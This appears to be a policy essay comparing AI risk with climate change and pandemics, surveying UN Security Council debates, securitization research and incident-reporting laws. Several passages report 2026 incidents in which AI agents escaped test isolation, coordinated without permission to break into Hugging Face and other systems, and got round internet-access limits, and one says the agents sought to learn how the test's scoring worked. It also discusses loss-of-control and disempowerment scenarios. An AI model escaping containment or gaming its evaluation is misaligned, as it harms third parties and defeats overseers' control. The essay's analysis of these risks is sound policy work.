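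People could lose influence to AI systems without any system disobeying anyone. Each company or ministry that hands a task to AI gains by it, and those that refuse fall behind. People might even grow richer while they lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

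The best-known public warning about AI compared it to sudden threats. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement did not mention climate change, and the press release's headline compared AI only to nuclear war.

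The signatories were comparing how much these risks matter, not how they work, so their sentence is weak evidence about which pattern they expected. But comparisons influence what people expect governments to do. Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons suggests emergency powers and tight state control, while comparing it to climate change suggests decades of bargaining. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, had told Reuters earlier that month that AI might prove more urgent than climate change. He said that the remedy for climate change was at least easy to name, which was to stop burning carbon, but that nobody knew the equivalent for AI.

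### Comparing them feature by feature

The two AI columns in this table are partly guesswork, because nothing on this scale has happened.

| | Climate change | Pandemic | Sudden harm from AI | Gradual harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Decades | Weeks, after years of neglect | Possibly days or weeks | Years or decades |
| Visibility | High, because scientists can measure it | High once people fall ill | Possibly low until it happens | Low, and it may look like prosperity |
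| Attribution | Each country's share is calculable | Often disputed | Often traceable to a developer or attacker | No single decision to blame |
| Number of sources | Nearly everyone | One infection can be enough | A few developers, more if they publish their models | A few developers, millions of users |
| Reversibility | Very slow | The outbreak ends, the deaths remain | Ranges from recoverable to permanent | Harder as dependence grows |
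| Can one country protect itself? | It can only adapt | Partly, for a time | Partly against misuse, hardly against loss of control | Partly, at a cost in competitiveness |

Gradual harm may still include sudden events. Chin cites as a precedent the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values within minutes. The move to automated trading had taken years, so the crash shows how slow adoption can end in abrupt failure. It is a poor example of lasting harm, though, because prices rebounded within half an hour.

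The biggest difference between climate change and gradual disempowerment is that climate change is easier to measure. Anyone can look up the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and governments argue far more about what to do than about the number. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is no outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. These figures would be useful, but none measures whether people have lost influence, since a company that uses AI for most of its decisions may still do what its customers want.

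AI risk has fewer sources than climate change or disease, which makes it look easier to govern. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, and they need huge data centres that are difficult to hide. A virus can emerge from any farm or market, and carbon dioxide comes from almost every building and vehicle. The advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, because nobody can then recall it. It also matters less for gradual harm, which depends on the millions of people and organisations that adopt the systems.

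AI risks differ more in whether they can be reversed than in how fast they arrive. Societies have recovered from terrible epidemics, and might also recover from an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is evidence that a collapse could spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument for permanence. Past tyrannies needed people to work and fight for them, and eventually failed if they could not support basic human needs. A state that no longer needed people could survive without meeting those needs.

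A country acting alone could probably do more about gradual harm from AI than about global warming. Most of the benefit of cutting its emissions goes to other countries, but keeping people in charge of its courts, army and tax system would benefit its own citizens whatever other countries do. It would lose growth, and perhaps military strength, so the temptation to give way would be strong. It has far less control over a pathogen. Chin classes that risk as mainly harming people involved in the activity, which is hard to accept because an epidemic would infect people who had never used an AI system.

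### Deudney's tests applied to AI

Deudney argued that pollution and war differ in the kind of harm they do, how far that harm is national, whether anyone intends it, and which organisations are suited to dealing with it. His case against the national security label was strong for pollution, but its strength for AI depends on which risk is being considered.

Using an AI-designed pathogen or attacking a power grid is violence in the ordinary sense, so his objection about the kind of harm fails there. The objection is also weak for a sudden loss of control, which Chin compares to the Chilean coup of 1973. The plotters in that case were human, but the army overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop it. Gradual disempowerment may involve no violence, and calling it a security threat stretches the word "security" in the way Deudney and Wæver warned against.

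AI comes from fewer countries than pollution does. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and their governments can inspect and regulate them. But the harm, like warming, crosses borders, and having so few source countries makes it easier to blame foreigners, as Deudney feared people would over pollution. The United States and China can each treat the other's systems as the danger and its own as the protection. Chin quotes David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, saying that to remain the leading power the United States "must win the AI race".

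AI risks differ most clearly in whether someone intends the harm. A government considering an AI-assisted attack may fear retaliation, so deterrence has some chance of working. Nobody intends to lose control of AI, and companies that keep developing it despite their own warnings are much like governments that keep emitting greenhouse gases. It is also unclear how the threat of retaliation would affect an AI system.

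Some of the work on AI risk suits security agencies, which know how to protect secrets from theft and trace attackers. A stolen model could be as dangerous as a stolen pathogen. But Kulveit and colleagues want help from economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, and they focus on decisions made by employers, tax officials, judges and voters. This resembles Deudney's view of environmental protection as work that involves nearly everyone.

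His point that "we" are the enemy applies to every AI risk except deliberate attack, because the people who build, fund and use AI systems are also endangered by them. In the most serious known incident of 2026, one American company's AI agents broke into another American company's systems.

### How much AI changes during one negotiation

The Pandemic Agreement took about 41 months to negotiate, from December 2021 to May 2025. One can estimate how far AI would advance during talks of the same length.

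A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this length is doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, which requires the system to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

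If the length of task that AI systems can do doubles every four months, it would double about ten times during 41 months of talks, growing about 1,000-fold. If the best system could do a one-hour task when the talks opened, the best system at the end could do one that takes a person about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR, a non-profit that produces the best-known measurements, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, which would give about 14 doublings and a 16,000-fold increase. Over METR's whole series since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, which would give only about six doublings and an 80-fold increase. Past measurements fall between these figures. METR put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in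 February 2026, which is between seven and eight doublings in 35 months. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so any longer estimate is an extrapolation.

Ebola shows why extrapolations like this can fail. In September 2014, cases in West Africa were doubling about every three weeks. At that rate, the 49 cases that Guinea first reported would grow to exceed the world's population after 28 doublings, or 19 months. The epidemic actually stopped at around 28,600 cases, a little over nine doublings, because responders isolated the sick and people changed how they cared for patients and buried the dead. AI progress could also slow, for example if developers run short of chips, electricity or money. Warming is far slower and steadier. At 0.2 to 0.3°C a decade, the planet warms by about 0.1°C or less in 41 months, so a climate treaty does not become outdated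 while delegates negotiate it.

Task length does not measure harm. Each new Ebola case is a harm in itself, and each fraction of a degree of warming does some damage, but an AI system that can do six months of programming may hurt nobody. A much weaker system could be dangerous if it gave a terrorist the one step he was missing. The calculation only shows how much AI systems could change while governments negotiate a treaty, so three years of talks might produce rules for systems that are no longer in use.

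Governments can act faster than this. The first COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months, or fewer than three AI doublings. The new outbreak rules after SARS took two years, or six doublings. But if negotiators finish the Pandemic Agreement's missing annex in May 2027 as planned, the whole process will have taken 65 months, or about 16 doublings.

### The warnings of 2026

Boin and colleagues expect smaller events to foreshadow a creeping crisis. Several incidents in 2026 look like such events. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more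 than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is far from a bid for power. But people had meant to contain the agents and failed, and the agents cooperated on a large scale without permission.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably caused it. The victim raised the alarm, much as other countries sometimes notice an outbreak before the country where it began reports it. The intrusion was much easier to trace than COVID-19, whose origin scientists still dispute. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached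 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Both companies paused some of their work:

- **OpenAI, August.** It stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It then restarted that run, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected customers.
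- **Anthropic, August.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.
- **OpenAI, September.** On 20 September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and Reuters reported that it had shelved its next public release, planned for October.

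Boin and colleagues warn that when authorities deal with a symptom, attention fades and the underlying threat can grow again unnoticed. Events at OpenAI partly fit this pattern, because another agent got past its limits about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. However, OpenAI's attention had not faded, since its second pause was wider than its first.

These pauses would be hard to imagine for climate change, because no small group of companies could stop a large part of the world's emissions within days. But they were voluntary, and each bound only the company that announced it. Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI paused. The incidents did little lasting damage that the public could see. As warnings, they resembled a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases more than a full hospital, and the developers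 responded by fixing their own procedures while government inquiries began.

### What each comparison leads people to expect

If AI risk resembles climate change, the main tools are monitoring, shared rules and action before the evidence is complete. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Critics could object that nobody can track so many small effects or say when they become dangerous. She answers that her model is more realistic because it is complex. She is right, but a regulator still needs a threshold, and she leaves how to set one to later work.

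Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle, often used in environmental law, already obliges states to regulate AI under the right to life in human rights law. The principle holds that where serious and irreversible harm is possible, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before preventing it. It suits AI because experts are so divided. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers, though not a majority, thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. Emissions kept rising after the 1992 climate convention included a version of it.

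The climate comparison also supports a pessimistic forecast, in which governments agree that the problem is serious, companies that profit from AI resist limits, and armed forces adapt AI to their own plans without reducing the danger. Gradual disempowerment would probably be harder to address than climate change. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, whereas ways to burn less coal are well known.

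If AI risk resembles a pandemic, the useful tools are early reporting, emergency powers and equipment prepared in advance. The comparison also predicts that, as in past pandemics, countries would hesitate to report incidents, others would punish those that did, governments would keep the best defences for their own people, and funding would run out after a year or two without an incident.

The pandemic comparison has a serious flaw for the worst outcomes. Countries learned from SARS and Ebola because the outbreaks ended and their institutions survived. After a permanent loss of control, nobody would be in a position to do better next time, so prevention would have to succeed the first time. For these decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes international monitoring and strict rules for advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, combined with her wider network for accumulative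 risks. This seems right for the risks as she defines them, but it is politically weak because the countries that would have to accept inspections are racing each other.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both comparisons. They argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", closer to electricity or the internet. They expect it to spread over decades, as fast as organisations can change, and they prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting who may build AI. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against their view, because AI agents escaped their limits in laboratories long before most organisations had adopted such agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better computer security would have prevented the escapes, and that companies routinely improve security by ordinary means.

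Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the gradual scenarios in particular. He thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. show societies sliding towards disaster without real opposition, and include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people who lose jobs or rights to AI to organise, strike, vote and perhaps fight, and countries to take different paths. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

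This is a fair criticism of scenarios that read like forecasts, but the climate record weakens it. Millions of people have noticed global warming, protested, and voted for parties that promised to stop it, yet emissions still rose. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate the objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder to organise. Jedlička is probably right that resistance would change how events unfold, but he has not shown that it would change the outcome.

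He proposes that the greatest disruption may come from the expectation of very powerful AI, before any such system exists. People and governments respond to what they believe is coming, as bank customers do when a rumour starts a run. Governments did this on a small scale when they imposed travel bans over Omicron before anyone knew how dangerous the variant was.

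## How governments have answered the claim that AI is a security threat

The Security Council first debated AI on 18 July 2023, three years before AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The danger was still mostly a forecast, as climate change had been for many members in 2007. The Council has held at least four more meetings on AI since the 2023 debate.

| Date | Convened by | Outside speakers | Subject |
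|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI in general |
| December 2024 | United States | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Yann LeCun of Meta | AI in conflicts |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Yejin Choi of Stanford | AI, peace and security |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Safety of the most capable systems |
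| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | The Red Cross, the International Peace Institute and Microsoft | Technology in armed conflict |

The first meeting ended without a resolution or a statement, and there is no sign that the Council adopted either at the other four. In 2014 it adopted Resolution 2177 on Ebola within days of an American request.

### From a general debate to the loss of control

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council that malicious use of AI could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" (*9381st meeting*, 2023). He welcomed calls for a new UN body and named among the possible models the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and the IPCC, which only assesses research. Clark made a more modest request for standards for testing the most capable systems. He said none existed, so governments had to rely on what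 companies told them.

Brazil's ambassador warned members "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating the discussion in the Security Council, a rare case of a diplomat using the Copenhagen School's own term to make its argument. He expected AI's largest effects to come from peaceful uses, and preferred to hold the discussion in the General Assembly.

Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting and spoke mainly about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and the targeting of journalists. Two of the field's best-known scientists disagreed before the Council about how serious the danger was. At the 2024 meeting, LeCun told members there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Nine months later, Bengio told the Council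 that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions.

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, describes the UN Security Council's September 2026 meeting as its first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. Australia's prime minister revealed the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. France argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. This was a securitizing move, but it invoked a fairly traditional threat, since the Council already deals with dangers such as terrorists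 obtaining pathogens.

The company heads went further. Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", The Indian Express reported. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to assess advanced systems. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. He spoke three days after one of his company's agents got round the limits on its internet access.

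It is odd for the people building a technology to ask the Security Council to worry about it. They know more about it than any diplomat, which gives their warning authority, but they also have an interest in how the Council responds. A company might welcome rules that it already meets and its smaller rivals do not. Clark raised this problem in 2023, when he warned that companies could capture their regulators if governments did not learn to test AI systems themselves. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the warning at face value and told the Council that "we cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

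The November debate focused again on war. Yeni Şafak reported that Guterres spoke about autonomous weapons, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" between companies and between countries. According to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026), 85 UN members took part. Latvia's ambassador had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, which she considered the General Assembly's job. She also announced an informal expert group on emerging threats, run jointly with Greece (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). The Council has had a similar group on climate since its members failed to agree on anything more formal. Narrowing the subject to armed conflict may make agreement easier, as the focus on peacekeepers did for AIDS in 2000, but it leaves out most of what worried Bengio and Amodei.

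### Who objects, and how the objections compare with those on climate

**The United States** has changed its position most. In 2023 its delegate welcomed further discussion in the Council, and Blinken later described a new international network of AI safety institutes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he repeated the position, saying that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that international bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices.

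Kratsios is right that governments understand these systems poorly, but that is also a reason to build shared ways of testing them, as Amodei had just proposed. Kratsios also argued that the government's main responsibility was to ensure that advances in superintelligence benefit American citizens and "safeguard their liberty and way of life", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. McLaren and Corry had described the same pattern in climate politics, where people who want to protect a high-energy way of life come to see limits on emissions as the threat.

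The American position resembles Russia's and India's objections to the climate resolution that Russia vetoed in 2021, but those governments could point to the UN climate convention as the proper place to negotiate. The United States has proposed no alternative forum for binding rules on AI, and President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The American refusal also matters more than Russia's did on climate. Emissions talks could continue without Russia's approval in the Security Council, but rules on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States, whose companies build many of the leading systems.

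**China** has moved the other way since 2007, when it said the Council lacked the professional competence to deal with climate change. In 2023 its ambassador claimed credit for first bringing AI to the Council's attention, at an informal meeting in 2021, and suggested that the Council study AI in conflicts. He wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". In September 2026 his successor, Fu Cong, attacked what he called a "quest for digital hegemony" by certain major powers, and asked for stronger emergency response and cooperation across borders.

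This support has required little of China so far. China also said in 2023 that each country should be free to govern AI according to its own national conditions, and no one has put forward a draft resolution that would bind it. As the largest emitter, China has reason to fear new climate obligations. On AI it is catching up with the United States, so it gains more from complaining about "exclusive clubs" and barriers to technology.

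**Russia** has been the most consistent. In 2023 its representative said that the Security Council was not an obvious place for the discussion, and called attempts to link AI with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He had asked an AI system whether AI was such a threat, and presented its list of cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as support for his view. He expected a proper expert discussion to take years, and opposed any supranational oversight body. In 2024 Russia warned against rules led by the West. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador accepted that keeping AI under human control comes first, but said that each state should decide how to do this and that talks between governments should proceed by consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, summarises his statement.

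Russia made nearly the same case against the climate draft, questioning the evidence and defending national sovereignty. The objection about evidence had some support in the case of climate, since researchers rank climate low among the causes of war. It was also reasonable for AI in 2023, but it is much weaker now that hundreds of agents have joined an attack on a company. The worry about Western rules is easier to understand, since three of the four outside speakers in September 2026 ran American companies. But negotiating by consensus gives every government a veto, including those that do not want an agreement.

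**India and several African states** complain mainly about access. In the November debate India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, criticised the use of export controls and licensing for "strategic one-upmanship", and said the Global South should not be "mere consumers" of AI (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). In 2025, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Algeria's foreign minister said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Sierra Leone's foreign minister said Africans had suffered from earlier inventions, including gunpowder, and asked for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies.

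India made a similar complaint about rich countries in 2021, when it voted against the climate draft and demanded climate finance from them. But climate finance is partly payment for damage others caused, whereas on AI these governments want a share of the technology itself, so the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines is a closer comparison. A limit on advanced AI might protect everyone, but a government with little access to AI could easily see it as another way of being left out.

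African governments were more willing to use the Security Council on climate than on AI. Niger was one of the two states that led the 2021 climate draft, and Kenya voted for it. On AI, Ghana said in 2023 that the rules should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake in them. Mozambique disagreed, telling the 2024 meeting that the Council had a crucial role. Small island states could tell the Council that warming would destroy them first, but nobody knows which country an AI catastrophe would reach first, so no group of governments has the same reason to keep pressing the Council on AI.

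### What states built outside the Council

The main UN institutions on AI came from the General Assembly. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Guterres, in *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, called the compact the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance. The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and Bengio is one of its co-chairs. As world leaders gathered in September 2026, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief treats AI as a danger that countries share, but the panel, like the IPCC, can only inform them. States have not created an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres named as a model alongside the IPCC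 in 2023.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened on 25 September 2025, the day after the Council's debate that year. Delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects and left military uses aside. Brazil had asked for this kind of ordinary politics. The Dialogue treats AI as a common concern, though many delegates are concerned more with development than with danger. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

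The United States and China have most directly accepted that AI is a shared threat. Before President Xi visited Washington on 24 September 2026, American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Arab News reported. The next day the United States announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its statement, China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

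The channel did not end the competition between the United States and China. Trump had told the General Assembly that week, "We're leading now over China by a lot", and promised to keep it that way. Washington and Moscow similarly set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons, because each wanted to avoid an accidental war and also to stay ahead. It is unclear which incidents the United States and China would have to tell each other about. In the Hugging Face attack, both the company whose agents broke in and the victim were American, so neither government would necessarily have had to tell the other.

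On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The accord treats AI mainly as a matter of company management. It is compatible with competing against China, because the companies accept checks on how they work but no limit on what they build. No Chinese company signed it, so it does not address the fear that a rival will be less careful.

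Governments have discussed AI as a matter of survival but have responded with advice, talks and promises, none of which is an exceptional measure in the Copenhagen School's sense.

### What official documents reveal

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts on AI from government, scientific organisations and the media. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the labels occurred together. They distinguished a *threat* approach, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from a *risk* approach, which looks for underlying causes and favours precautions and regulation.

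They found both in the American government. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in its report. "Militarization" made up 10.7 per cent of the labels for that report and 1.6 per cent for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while "regulation" made up 3.3 per cent for the report and 20.3 per cent for the order. Scientists' statements mostly presented humanity as what needed protecting. One exception was a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who worried about the "free world" losing to China.

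Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations. Security bodies may write about enemies because that is their job, or the language may depend on who is president, since most of the threat texts date from Trump's first term. Their sample is too small to show which explanation is right. The commission's report and Biden's order, for example, differ in author, purpose, year and president. Word counts can also give a misleading picture of what a government does. Biden's order reads like routine regulation, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on their most powerful models.

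They conclude that managing AI as a risk leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than fighting it as a threat. This is plausible, and the health cases offer some support, but the study behind this conclusion looked at language and did not measure its effects.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025 by mapping which words tend to appear within 15 words of each other. In EU texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health", and the most influential terms concerned product certification. In American texts, it was associated with "robustness" and "reliability". In Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was associated with "stability", and the labelling of AI-generated content was a prominent topic. Guo and Zhang argue that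 the three governments use the same words for different things, so their agreement on principles hides the fact that they are not talking about the same thing.

Part of the difference probably comes from the language, since a word that covers both safety and security will have different neighbours from a word that covers only one. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so they describe a policy that has partly ended. And negotiators can agree on a definition even if their governments' documents use a word differently. But the finding matters for the incident channel, because Chinese officials might regard a system that spreads alarming rumours as a safety incident, while American officials would be more likely to think of one that breaks out of a laboratory. This possible mismatch supports Bengio's request to the Council for a common definition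 of AI incidents.

### Why great powers rarely unite against a threat to everyone

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied *macrosecuritization*, the attempt to persuade governments that some danger threatens all of humanity. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's summary of his 2023 work, great powers may find room to agree when the survival of humanity is the dominant concern, but when each is mainly worried about its own security, rivalry leads them to put national power first. Sears thought this was the main reason past attempts failed. Buzan and Wæver had suggested a related cause in 2009, that people identify more readily with a state than with humanity because a state has a clear opponent.

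The Security Council's record fits Sears's explanation fairly well. The United States and China quarrelled over COVID-19 for months while it killed hundreds of thousands of people, but all the members agreed on Ebola, which didn't affect any great power's position. AI affects those positions more than any disease does. Sears's explanation can become circular, however, if the only evidence that national security dominated is that the powers failed to agree. Speeches provide other evidence, because they show what governments cared about before any negotiation ended. Kratsios and Trump spoke about American citizens and the American lead.

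Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic. They point out that a government acting for national reasons can protect other countries too. If the United States makes its companies guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists will also find the models harder to steal. A rule that limits what AI systems can do in biology, or tightens the screening of DNA orders, reduces the danger of an epidemic everywhere. They cite biological weapons, which states gave up on national security grounds before negotiating the 1972 convention that banned them. But they also warn that a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive lead.

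The biological weapons example is less reassuring than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors to discover it.

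## What the climate and pandemic record suggests for AI rules and institutions

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the Security Council by passing binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anyone writing such rules must decide which claims about AI to rely on, how developers should report accidents, which agency should be in charge, and who may use the most dangerous capabilities. They must also decide what to offer countries that have no large AI developers, and who will pay once alarm about AI fades. Governments have faced a version of each choice over climate change or disease.

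### Which claims to rely on

The security case for HIV/AIDS lost support partly because campaigners had tied it to claims about armies and collapsing states that researchers later mostly could not confirm. The claim that AI could cause human extinction is less likely to lose support this way, because nobody can test it in advance. But some AI warnings include dates, such as Bengio's 2025 statement to the Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. If that hasn't happened by 2035, his forecast may look as poor as Gore's forecast of AIDS deaths does now.

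Tom Johansmeyer worries about the opposite problem, that an exaggerated fear persists despite the evidence against it. In *AI and Cyber* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he warned against the "premature securitisation" of AI and compared it to cyberwar. Two RAND Corporation analysts announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming. Almost twenty years later, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that no cyberwar had ever happened and none was likely, but officials and insurers kept describing it as real. Johansmeyer thought fear of AI was following the same path. Governments might treat AI as a threat to deter, which could cause needless escalation, and neglect problems that hurt people now.

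Part of this argument is now out of date. He complained that writers on AI and cyber security kept saying "could" and "may" because they had so little experience to draw on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in by AI agents, and the company concluded that such attacks were no longer theoretical. His warning about escalation still seems right, though. For several days nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were, and a government that quickly blamed a foreign enemy would have been wrong.

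California's approach depends less on forecasts. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may be the wrong ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) makes large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and gives officials some means of checking. Its supporters need only show that the risk is serious enough to be worth measuring. If the evidence proved reassuring, lawmakers could relax the rules without embarrassing anyone.

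AI has no death toll comparable to that of AIDS, so the case for strict limits has to rest partly on forecasts. The best evidence at present supports a narrower claim, that developers have repeatedly failed to contain their own agents. That claim could become outdated too if developers get better at containment, and people who rely on it now should be ready to acknowledge the change.

### What happens to a developer that reports an accident

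After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, other governments banned its travellers, which gave countries a reason to delay reporting new variants. Similarly, an AI developer that admits an accident might lose customers, pay a fine or have to stop a training run.

Three sets of rules now require developers to report, including the EU's Code of Practice and a New York law. Companies can sign the Code as a way of complying with the EU AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final form of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

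| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
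| Start | Signatories from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

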